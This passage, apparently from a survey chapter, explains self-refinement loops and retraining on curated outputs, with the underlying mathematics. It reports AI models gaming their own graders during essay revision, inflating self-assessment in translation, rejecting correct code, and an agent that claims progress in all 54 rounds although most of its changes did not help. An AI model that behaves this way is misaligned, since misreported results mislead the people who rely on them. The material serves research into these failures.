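Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, but it hasn't said publicly whether it still uses repeated critique and revision. In a January 2026 post about a new constitution, Anthropic wrote that its approach had "evolved significantly" since 2023. The new constitution explains the reasons behind the desired behaviour, whereas the old one was a list of separate principles. Claude uses the new constitution to write training conversations and replies, and to rank possible replies. Any of these steps could include several rounds of revision,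 but the post doesn't mention any.

A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog reported that training on examples of good behaviour was often insufficient. Teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective, and combining the two appeared to work best. This is a reason to doubt that fine-tuning on revised replies is enough by itself.

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) still uses the original kind of loop, in this case to create training data under two different constitutions. For a question about stealing a wallet, both constitutions led to similar final replies, and the third critique under one of them listed no further problems. For a prompt related to existential risk, the final replies differed substantially. The written principles can therefore affect the loop's final reply, though perhaps only on questions where the principles conflict.

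The critic may also apply values that aren't among the written principles. *Reflect* (2026) adapted Self-Refine to follow a constitution and found that the model sometimes judged replies by general helpfulness and harmlessness, or other principles it had probably absorbed in earlier training. This lowered its performance on the intended principles, so the researchers rewrote the prompts to refer explicitly to the constitution.

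## Essay revision graded by the model that writes

A grading rubric leaves room for interpretation. If one model both writes and grades an essay, its scores can rise without the essay getting better. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) checked for this by having people grade the same drafts as the model, using the same rubric. They describe their study as the first to show model and human scores diverging in a self-refinement loop when both follow identical criteria.

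### Five rounds of essay editing

The experiment began with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, commented on each essay, scored it from 1 to 10, and used the comments and scores to write a new version. Five rounds gave six versions of each essay, including the original. The rubric covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth of ideas, vividness of detail, and style.

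The human graders were 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them graded each version. No grader saw two versions of the same essay, so they couldn't give an essay credit just for improving on an earlier draft.

GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds, GPT-3.5's scores rose far above the human ones and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation. On the other three criteria, the human scores stopped rising after the first revision or fell in the last few rounds.

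GPT-3.5 also graded every version separately, without seeing the conversation that had produced it. These scores stayed close to the human ones, unlike the scores it gave within that conversation.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and grader have the same blind spots, so the essays move towards text that both misjudge. The separate grades count against this, because the same model should have had those blind spots when it graded each essay on its own. The grader in the loop may instead have raised the score because its earlier advice was in view and the new draft followed it. If so, freezing the weights and the rubric isn't enough to keep the standard constant, because the conversation changes how the grader applies the rubric.

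The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. GPT-3.5's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles saw one round, and the gap was larger when both saw three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This is a problem for the advice explanation too, since a grader that sees three rounds should reward compliance whatever the writer sees. With only 23 essays, though, the study could have missed a real gap.

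The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Its scores were still higher than the human ones, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Two models are too few to establish an effect of model size, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the experiment with 2025 or 2026 models. *Review Arcade* (2026) studied a related problem with newer models, including GPT-5.4, as reviewers of scientific papers, but it didn't test whether rephrasing a paper to game a model's review would also work on human reviewers.

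### How scores can rise without training

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that training a model against a judge can make its answers more convincing without making them more correct. The essay loop never changed the model's weights, but Wahi (2026) explains in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a system can also exploit a judge's mistakes through the text in its prompt or the choice of which outputs to keep.

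In the essay loop, the grader's comments become part of the writer's prompt, so they change which drafts the writer is likely to produce. If the grader scores ornate language as depth, a comment that the draft lacks depth leads the writer to add ornate language, and the score goes up. Wahi describes a working system that searched for better prompts. One new prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was the actual task, stayed the same.

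Keeping only the best-scoring draft can inflate scores even if the comments have no effect. Suppose every draft deserves a 6, but the grader gives each one a 5 or a 7 at random. Once any draft gets a 7, the best score stays at 7, even though no draft is better than the others.

| Rewrites so far | Average score of the draft kept | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6 |
| 1 | 6.50 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 6 |
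| 5 | 6.97 | 6 |

The average score rises because the loop gets more chances to find a draft that the grader overrates. Overrating affects the choice of draft only when it varies between drafts. A grader that added one point to every draft would lead to the same choice as a perfect grader.

Selection can't explain the essay results, because each new version replaced the last one whatever its score. But many other loops keep a revision only if the model prefers it.

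### Measuring self-bias

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied a loop of this kind. They define self-bias as the model's score for its own output minus the true score, averaged over many outputs. If a model gives three of its translations 8, 7 and 9 when each deserves a 6, its self-bias is 2. Because large errors in opposite directions can average to zero, they also measure how lopsided the errors are, using distance skewness, which runs from 0 when the errors are symmetric to 1 when every error is the same size and in the same direction.

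The study covered six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. In the translation task, they translated sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error lowered the score by one point and each major error by five, down to a minimum of −25. One graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before revision and after ten rounds.

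| Model | Self-bias before | Self-bias after | Skewness before | Skewness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |

GPT-4's self-bias grew by about 6.5 points, more than the penalty for a major error. GPT-3.5's grew less, but started close to the maximum of 25. The student found no measurable improvement in any of the three models' translations. These figures come from a single rater, though automatic scores on a larger sample in all four languages also showed self-bias growing.

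One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4's first translation described four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation began with "Presently" instead of "At this point" but still described rats with diabetes. The rater again scored it −11, while GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

Self-bias can also grow while the output improves. In a second task, the models had to write a text containing about 30 given concepts. GPT-3.5 included all of them in about 2% of its first texts and about 20% by the fifth round, but its own estimate of its success rose much faster. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4, which had started at about 40%, improved much after that round. Self-bias also increased over the rounds on 100 mathematics problems.

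Xu and colleagues tested selection separately by having three smaller models each write several translations and pick the one they scored highest. With 32 candidates instead of one, Llama 2 7B's self-bias rose from 8.75 to 20.9, Mixtral's from 12.4 to 18.5 and DeepSeekMoE's from 14.8 to 18.5. The models did no rewriting, so selection alone was enough to produce much of the effect, as in the example with random grades.

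The models' stylistic preferences also seem to contribute. When GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased another system's translations, the paraphrases were mostly worse, but the models treated them as improvements. In the main loop, the translations also became more fluent and easier to understand by an automatic measure, while their accuracy stayed flat. This resembles the earlier finding that polishing can smooth the wording without correcting the mistakes.

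### Outside scorers and larger models

An outside scorer, InstructScore, reduced self-bias in the translation loop. It compared each translation with a human reference and reported the location, type and severity of each error, but did not supply a correction. Over five rounds, translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini improved steadily on an automatic quality measure. The human rater's score for GPT-4's translation of the sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. As with the school maths problems, GPT-4 could fix a mistake once something else had found it. But a scorer with access to a correct translation has a large advantage, and in ordinary use no such translation exists.

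Using a larger model helped less decisively. Self-bias kept growing in the versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It levelled off after the fifth round in the 70-billion version, though that model still overrated its translations.

Newer judges also prefer their own work, but a judge's own answer may be better, so *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats adjusting for quality as central to measuring this preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addressed this by comparing how different judges ranked the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. The preference was about 8% weaker when the judges could see which model had written each answer, so hiding the names would not have helped. A grader from the same company may not be independent enough either, because earlier studies that *Who Judges Matters* reviews found that judges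 favour models from their own family.

### Critics that find faults in good work

A critic can also make a loop worse by being too harsh. In *Autoreason*, a paper about a revision method of the same name, SHL0MS (2026) argues that a model asked to find problems will almost always report some, even in a good document, and that the reviser will rarely refuse to act on them. The loop then keeps editing text it should leave alone.

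Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often models reject correct work. They gave five models a description of what a program should do and either a correct or a faulty implementation, with no tests to run. One prompt asked only whether the program met the description. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks.

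| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

For all five models, the prompt that asked for a fix produced more false rejections than the prompt that asked only for a verdict. Every prompt asked for the verdict first, so GPT-4o became stricter before it had written any explanation. Its rate of accepting faulty programs fell from 2.4% with the shortest prompt to zero, but that gain is small compared with the nearly threefold rise in correct programs rejected. Nearly half of the explanations for false rejections gave faulty logic as the reason, and another 14% cited a requirement that the description didn't contain.

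These were single judgements, but we can estimate their effect in a loop that revises a program until the critic accepts it. Suppose each unnecessary revision has a 10% chance of breaking a correct program, and the critic's errors are independent from round to round. With GPT-4o's false rejection rate of 26.2%, about 97% of correct programs would be accepted without breaking. With a rate of 73.2%, only about 79% would. The real share of broken programs could be larger or smaller, since a critic that wrongly rejects a program once may well reject it again for the same reason.

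Some critics are too lenient. In the mathematics tests of Self-Refine, the model approved almost everything, including wrong answers. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) found that weaker models can both miss real errors in the use of software tools and call some correct steps wrong.

SHL0MS's remedy is to compare the existing draft with its revisions. In each round, a critic lists problems, a writer revises the draft, and another instance of the model combines the two versions. Three judges who haven't seen the conversation then rank the existing draft, the revision and the combination. The loop ends when the existing draft ranks first twice in a row.

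On five business-writing tasks, a harsh critic was the best of five methods after one round, averaging 29.0 out of 35 points from a panel of model judges. Autoreason came third with 22.2. After the other methods had run for 15 rounds, Autoreason led with 27.8, and the harsh critic had 22.0. Fault-finding may therefore be less useful once the obvious faults are gone. But the points only rank the methods against each other, so the harshly criticised drafts may not have got worse, and no people judged the writing.

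The results on programming problems are stronger evidence because hidden tests graded the solutions. With Claude Haiku 3.5, Autoreason solved 40% of problems, compared with 31% for choosing the best of six attempts with the same amount of computation. Ordinary critique and revision did worse than the model's first attempt. With the more capable Haiku 4.5, every method solved 60%, so protecting the old draft made no difference.

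### Agents that report progress every time

An agent that acts on its own for a long time can misjudge both its work and the effects of that work. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to get more visitors to sign up. A program simulated the visitors and counted the sign-ups, but the agent couldn't see the simulation. In each of six rounds, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator decided whether to keep it.

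The researchers compared three evaluators, with three runs for each. The first accepted whatever the agent said was an improvement. The second was a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. It had instructions to reject a change unless there was good evidence for it. The third accepted a change only if the number of simulated sign-ups increased. The site started with about 33 sign-ups.

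| Evaluator | Accepted changes that didn't help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of its changes left sign-ups unchanged or lowered them. In one run, it removed unnecessary steps and rewrote the landing page, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three rounds. It then added a testimonial and other standard marketing features, and sign-ups fell to 91, but the agent recorded six improvements in a row.

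The third evaluator's perfect record follows from its rule, because it saw the same count the researchers used to measure success. The stronger model's results are more informative. It still accepted many harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the helpful ones. On a second task, where the evaluator could check five stated requirements by reading the files, the same model accepted no useless changes. Its trouble on the first task was therefore at least partly a lack of information, since it could see that a page had become longer but not how the simulated visitors would react.

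This was a small pilot with one agent model, and the size of the effect depends on how the researchers programmed the visitors. The sign-up count was also an imperfect measure of success. In one run, the agent removed email verification and sign-ups rose, but the stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts, a judgment many site owners would share.

### Monitoring drift with SAHOO

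SAHOO (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) is a monitoring system designed to stop a self-improvement loop before it goes wrong. It tracks how far each answer has moved from the first one, whether the answer still follows explicit rules, and how likely quality is to fall below its earlier best. The loop stops if any of these measures crosses a limit, if quality stops changing, or after 20 rounds.

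The first measure, the Goal Drift Index, is a weighted average of four kinds of change: meaning (38%), the statistical distribution of answers (29%), structure (21%) and vocabulary (12%). The researchers set the limit at 0.44, based on examples in which people had labelled drift. The index measures distance from the first answer, not whether a change was good, so correcting a badly wrong answer could raise it as much as ruining a good one. It is also not very sensitive to meaning. Two unrelated texts would typically score about 0.5 on the meaning component, which adds only 0.19 to the index.

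Sahoo and colleagues ran the loop with Qwen3 8B on 63 tasks of each of three types.

| Task | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| School-level mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

The answers to programming and mathematics tasks never broke the explicit rules. Answers to the truthfulness tasks contained 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications, and their quality hardly rose. This fits the earlier evidence that revision helps least when the model lacks a fact.

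It's hard to credit the monitoring for these results, because the researchers didn't run the same loop without it. They say an unmonitored loop would probably drift more, but they give no measurements. Low drift is also partly built in, since the loop stops when the index passes its limit. And the system scored quality against a reference solution and used the scores to guide the next attempt, so the gains are weak evidence of how a model would do if it had to grade itself without one.

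The paper also gives two percentages for the 173 of 189 tasks that converged, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The second matches the count. The number of tasks used to set the limits is six in one passage and 18 in another.

The figures for reversals have a similar problem. Sahoo and colleagues counted 170 falls in quality, 117 of them in one task. That task had at most 20 rounds, so it can't have had 117 falls unless the method counts some rounds more than once. The model appeared to alternate between two ways of solving it, which could be a real cycle, and the monitor flagged it.

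## Retraining on outputs that a fixed reward selects

Developers can also retrain a model repeatedly on the outputs that a critic picks. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the long-run effect of this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, the model produces K candidates and a critic with a fixed reward picks one. Repeating this step many times produces a set of picks, and the developers refit the model to that set before the next round.

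Such a loop can arise without anyone planning it. The image generator Midjourney shows four versions of a picture, and the user chooses one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from the users' choices. The dataset contains neither the rejected pictures nor any scores.

### How the critic picks

Ferbach and colleagues use a version of the Bradley–Terry model that works for any number of candidates. The chance of picking a candidate is exp(its reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all candidates. If four candidates have rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2, the values of exp(reward) are 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so their chances of being picked are about 8%, 8%, 22% and 61%.

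The rule gives each output a single number, so it can't describe a judge whose preferences run in a circle.

### From one round to many

Let p(t) be the model's distribution after t rounds, so that p(t)(x) is the chance that it produces output x. If refitting is perfect, the new model produces each output exactly as often as it appears among the picks. This gives

p(t+1)(x) = p(t)(x) · H(x)

where H(x) is the average of K·exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + the sum of exp(r) over the other K − 1 candidates). An output becomes more common if H is above 1 and rarer if H is below 1.

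When K is large, the sum in the denominator is close to K times M(t), the average of exp(r) over everything the model currently produces. The factor K cancels, which leaves

p(t+1)(x) = p(t)(x) · exp(r(x)) / M(t)

M(t) is the same for every output, so each round multiplies an output's share by exp(r) and then rescales all the shares to sum to 1. After t rounds, p(t) is therefore proportional to p(0)·exp(t·r).

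Suppose a base model outputs A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Round | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 1.46 | 2.49 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 1.94 | 4.22 |
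| 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 2.00 | 4.60 |

B's share rises for two rounds and then falls, although its reward never changes. At first B is better than most of what the model produces, but once C is common, B is worse than average.

The loop converges, but almost none of the base model's behaviour remains. The KL divergence from the base model approaches ln 100, or about 4.6, because C made up one hundredth of the base model's outputs. In general, the limit is ln(1/s), where s is the share of the base model's outputs that have the highest reward, so the loop drifts further when those outputs are rarer at the start. If they were one in a million, the limit would be 13.8.

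This is the same compounding as in the DPO example, where each round took the previous model as its reference. Ferbach and colleagues show that, for large K, t rounds of selection give the same model as optimising the reward once with a KL penalty of β = 1/t. Ten rounds therefore reduce the effective penalty to a tenth of its value after one round, even though no setting has changed.

A small K slows the process but doesn't change its endpoint. H can never exceed K, so with K = 2 no output's share can more than double in a round. In the example, C reaches only 13% after five rounds with K = 2, compared with 94% when K is large.

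### Why the reward rises and its variance vanishes

If all the candidates have the same reward, the critic's pick is random and the model learns nothing from it. Selection can only raise the average if the candidates differ. For large K, the gain is exact:

M(t+1) = M(t) + variance of exp(r) / M(t)

In the example, M starts at 1.22 and the variance is 0.63, so the first round adds 0.51. The next four rounds add 1.46, 2.09, 1.30 and 0.52. The gain is largest in the third round, when A, B and C are all fairly common, and then shrinks as C replaces the others.

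Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result for any K of at least 2. Each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of exp(r), divided by the highest possible value of exp(r). Since the average can't exceed that highest value, the gains and therefore the variances have finite sums, so the variance must shrink to zero. A model is a fixed point of this loop only if all its outputs have the same reward.

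When the variance in reward reaches zero, the model can still produce more than one output, but only if those outputs tie for the highest reward. Selection never changes the ratio between tied outputs. If C had been two outputs with base shares of 0.8% and 0.2%, the final model would produce them 80% and 20% of the time.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The critic's reward is the same in every round.
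- Refitting reproduces the picks perfectly, which requires unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution.
- Rewards have an upper limit, and the base model already gives some probability to outputs at or arbitrarily near that limit. For convergence in KL divergence, it must give some probability to outputs exactly at the limit.

Real training meets the second assumption only roughly. A model that learns from 1,000 picks could easily miss an output as rare as one in 10,000, even if the critic would score it highest. A real model can also generalise from its picks and produce new outputs, which the formula doesn't allow.

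None of this requires the reward to be right.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and used a reward to select 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed a plane, the generator ended up making almost only planes. They then used the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. Although this reward wasn't designed to favour any class, the class shares still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

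### Mixing in real data

Developers can hold the loop back by adding real data to the picks in every round. Let α be the share of real data in each training set. The update becomes

p(t+1) = α · real data + (1 − α) · picks

Ferbach and colleagues show that a model retrained on real data and its own unselected outputs converges to the model that best fits the real data. This requires that the model starts close to that best fit, that it can fit the real data well, and that the share of its own outputs in the training data is small enough given how well it can fit.

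With selection, the real data is no longer a fixed point, because the critic still shifts the model towards higher rewards. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, derived a formula for the point where this shift balances the effect of the real data when K is large. The table shows the result for the example, with real data that has the same shares as the base model.

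| Real data in each round | A | B | C | KL divergence from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.61 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 1.4% | 88.2% | 3.70 |
| 50% | 51.9% | 7.1% | 41.0% | 1.22 |
| 90% | 87.7% | 10.2% | 2.1% | 0.01 |

Including real data in every training set prevents collapse but doesn't keep the model at its starting point. Even when half of every training set is real, C is 41 times as common as in the real data. A fixed amount of real data from an earlier round wouldn't prevent collapse, since later rounds of selection would gradually remove its influence.

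For small K, real data is guaranteed to limit how far repeated selection can amplify an output if α is above (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two candidates and 75% for four. This is because each selection can multiply an output's share by at most K. With four candidates and 80% real data, Ferbach and colleagues' bound keeps every output at most four times as common as in the real data. Zhao and colleagues also proved that, under the same condition, the loop converges to the same endpoint from any starting model. Each round multiplies the distance from the endpoint by at most K(1 − α), which is 0.8 in this example.

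These shares of real data are large, and they may be higher than necessary. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop converges below the threshold. In the large-K case, any positive share of real data is enough if the base model sometimes produces top-reward outputs. Real images also made up two thirds of the training data in the CIFAR-10 experiment, a larger share than many developers could supply. The classes stayed about equally common, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

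Real data also makes the result less sensitive to small errors in the reward. Suppose two outputs have rewards of 2.00 and 1.99. Without real data, the first eventually gets all the probability, but if its reward were 0.02 lower, the second would get it all instead. Zhao and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can replace the endpoint entirely. But with a gap of 0.01, the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities takes about 69 rounds to double, so a loop of ten rounds would hardly show the effect. With four candidates and 80% real data, changing every reward by up to 0.1 moves at most 10% of the probability, however long the loop runs.

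### Critics who disagree

The original theorem uses a single reward, but users' tastes differ. Zhao and colleagues add random variation to the reward each time someone judges an output. If the variation is equally large for all outputs, retraining without real data still ends at the same point.

If the variance of the reward differs between outputs, those with more variable rewards gain an advantage. For large K, the loop selects on the average of exp(reward), which a few very high rewards can raise a lot. Suppose one output always gets a reward of 2, while another's reward is normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The second has an effective reward of 1.5 + 1.2²/2 = 2.22, so it eventually displaces the first, although its average reward is lower.

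Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied retraining in which each output is picked using one of two fixed rewards, drawn at random with fixed odds. If the two rewards favour clearly different outputs, the model converges to a mixture of the outputs each one favours, in roughly the proportions in which the rewards are used. In Constitutional AI, a randomly drawn principle could keep a single draft changing forever, but a model's distribution can settle under the same conditions because it can contain both kinds of output at once.

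Suppose 70% of the picks in the example use rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and the other 30% use 2, 1 and 0. For large K, the loop settles at about 24% A and 76% C. B disappears, although both sets of rewards rank it second. Falahati and colleagues describe the mixture as a fair compromise, and in an idealised case it matches a weighted form of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains between parties. But the compromise is in how often each side gets its favourite, and an output that would satisfy both sides moderately well can still disappear.

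*The Alignment Game* (2025) proves that when two curators have different preferences, repeated Bradley–Terry selection can't simultaneously keep all the disputed outputs, give the curators equal influence and reach an endpoint independent of the starting model. The mixture result depends on the starting model to some extent, since it assumes that the base model already produces some of each side's favourite outputs.

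The second group could also be saboteurs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) describes a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform. If the saboteurs' values of exp(reward) are positively correlated with the honest users' values, the honest users' average still rises. If the correlation is negative, the average is no longer guaranteed to rise and may fall or oscillate.

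The result can still be good when the guarantee fails. In the example, the reversed rewards are negatively correlated with the originals, yet the average reward of the 70% who use the original rewards rises from 0.11 to about 1.53. If the base model had already produced mostly C, the 30% who use the reversed rewards would have lowered that average. Wei and Zhang also conclude that adding real data isn't a sufficient defence, because their lower bound on the honest users' average can then fall below its value for the real data. Real data may still help in that case, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

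### A critic that accepts or rejects

Selection can move a model towards a central point instead of an extreme. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a fixed filter that accepts an output if it is close enough to what the filter predicts. For a simple statistical model that fits a straight line, they proved that retraining on the accepted outputs eventually moves the model to the centre of the filter's predictions. Making the filter stricter changes how fast the model gets there, but not where it ends up.

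Whether this helps depends on where the model starts. Suppose the true slope of a line is 2.0 and the filter is centred on 2.1. A model with a slope of 2.5 improves as it approaches 2.1, but one with a slope of 2.02 gets worse. As in the toy loop with a word target, the process converges to the critic's target, even if that target is wrong.

The early gains can be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered images. The digits became sharp and looked comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the digits degraded badly. The filter supplied knowledge that the small generator lacked, so this result is weak evidence about a model that filters its own work.

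### Repeated training without selection

If the critic gives every output the same reward, H is 1 everywhere and the model should not change. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in language models. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

The researchers gave a model one of seven traits by training it on a small set of examples. The traits included sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss") and pessimism about the chipmaker Nvidia's shares. This model then answered open-ended prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model on its answers. That copy produced the data for the next one, and so on. The researchers did not select among the answers. A second version used free-form documents instead of chat replies.

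GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait. Traits usually stayed level or faded, and only 12 of the 270 runs with documents showed amplification. With enough training data in each cycle, the bliss trait lasted for 20 cycles without growing.

The exceptions in the chat version were fragile. The lucky trait grew with 24 planted examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, but with 26 planted examples it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. The researchers repeated the case where it grew ten times, starting from the same model with the trait and changing only the random seed, and it never grew again. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten such repeats. When they also replanted the trait with a new seed, the growth did not recur in any of the cases they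 repeated. Amplification in the document version was somewhat easier to reproduce.

When a trait did grow in these two versions, the text usually got worse. One model reached nearly the maximum score for luckiness with replies that were mostly lucky emojis.

### Preference training and restarts

Traits grew much more reliably under DPO. To imitate users who always prefer the newest version, Roe and colleagues labelled the latest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected in each cycle, then continued training the latest model. The labelling rule worked as a fixed critic that rewarded whatever distinguished the latest model from the initial one, even though no judge read the answers.

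The lucky and bliss traits rose from cycle to cycle over a wide range of settings, and in some runs they reached an extreme. GPT-4o-mini mostly scored the answers as coherent, though the sentences became very short in a bliss run that the researchers examined closely. This makes preference training the more worrying case, because a model can change a lot and still seem to work.

Restarting from the initial model in each cycle mostly removed the effect, even with the same labelling rule. The one exception was the combination of a constant learning rate and a large dataset per cycle, where scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

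The protection from restarting may depend on how thoroughly each cycle trains the model. Suppose the latest model's odds of showing a trait are twice the initial model's. If DPO restarted from the initial model and reached its exact optimum, the new odds would be 2^(1/β) times the initial model's, which is twice with β = 1 and 1,024 times with β = 0.1. Real training stops far short of the optimum, and the exception came from settings that would bring it closer. So restarting limits how much change can build up in the weights, but the preferred answers still pass the trait to the next model.

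### Whether selection causes the drift

Roe and colleagues' results fit the idea that selection drives steady drift. Copying without selection mostly preserved or weakened a trait, while selecting consistently in one direction strengthened it. The rare cases where a trait grew under copying alone look more like chance. In the document runs shown for Qwen3 32B, for example, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50, and smaller samples vary more.

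Selection can't be the whole explanation, because restarted DPO used the same preferences and mostly showed no growth. Selection's effect also has to accumulate from one model to the next. In Ferbach and colleagues' loop, it accumulates through the data, since perfect refitting copies every change into the next model. In the restarted language models, imperfect copying may have cancelled much of the effect. Copying can also do harm. Roe and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wang and others in which a political bias in GPT-2 grew as the model trained on its own political articles.

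The comparison between copying and DPO changes the training method as well as the selection. A cleaner test would keep ordinary fine-tuning and restarts, but have a fixed judge pick the answer it scores highest from several candidates before each cycle. If the trait then grew, and grew faster with more candidates, selection would clearly be the cause. Roe and colleagues didn't run this test. They also trained their models on small datasets of single-turn answers and measured each trait with only 12 questions. For language models, the formula p(0)·exp(t·r) is therefore still a prediction about ideal retraining, and its best experimental support comes from work on images.

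## Several rounds of training against one reward model

The selection loop settles on whatever its fixed reward ranks highest, even if that reward is wrong. Real reward models are always somewhat wrong, because they learn people's preferences from a limited number of comparisons. Training against one tends to improve answers at first and make them worse later.

### How true quality rises and falls

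Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this training can go before the answers get worse. Asking people to rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy then served as the fixed critic in reinforcement learning. The gold model scored the same answers, but its scores did not affect the training.

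The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The gold score closely followed the formula

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, log is the natural logarithm, and the base model scores 0. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger α makes the early gains faster, and a larger β makes them wear off sooner. This β is unrelated to the one that sets the strength of a KL penalty.

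The score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. It returns to zero where log d = α/β, which is always about 2.7 times as far from the base model as the peak. With α = 3β, the peak is at d = e², or about 7.4, and the return to zero is at d = e³, or about 20. Beyond that, the answers are worse than before training. The peak can't be detected from the proxy's score, because that score eventually rises roughly in proportion to d.

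Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and were higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the model trained against them mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Surprisingly, a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the base model. It only made training settle closer to that model, which had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty for moving away from the base model can stop a loop near the peak gold score but can't raise that peak.

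### What it costs to freeze the reward model

Gao and colleagues attribute the lost quality mainly to two kinds of error. One is random noise in the proxy's scores. If the noise and true quality are normally distributed with equal variance, true quality rises only half as much as the proxy's score, but it doesn't fall. The other error appears when training produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better in its training data, so it keeps rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think this second error causes most of the eventual fall, which β describes.

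Developers can reduce it by collecting new comparisons of the model's latest answers and training a new reward model on them. Suppose they divide the distance d into k equal rounds and use a new reward model in each. One round adds (d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)), so all k rounds add up to

d·(α − β·log d + β·log k)

This is a gain of β·d·log k over keeping one reward model throughout. The table shows the predicted true score for α = 3 and β = 1.

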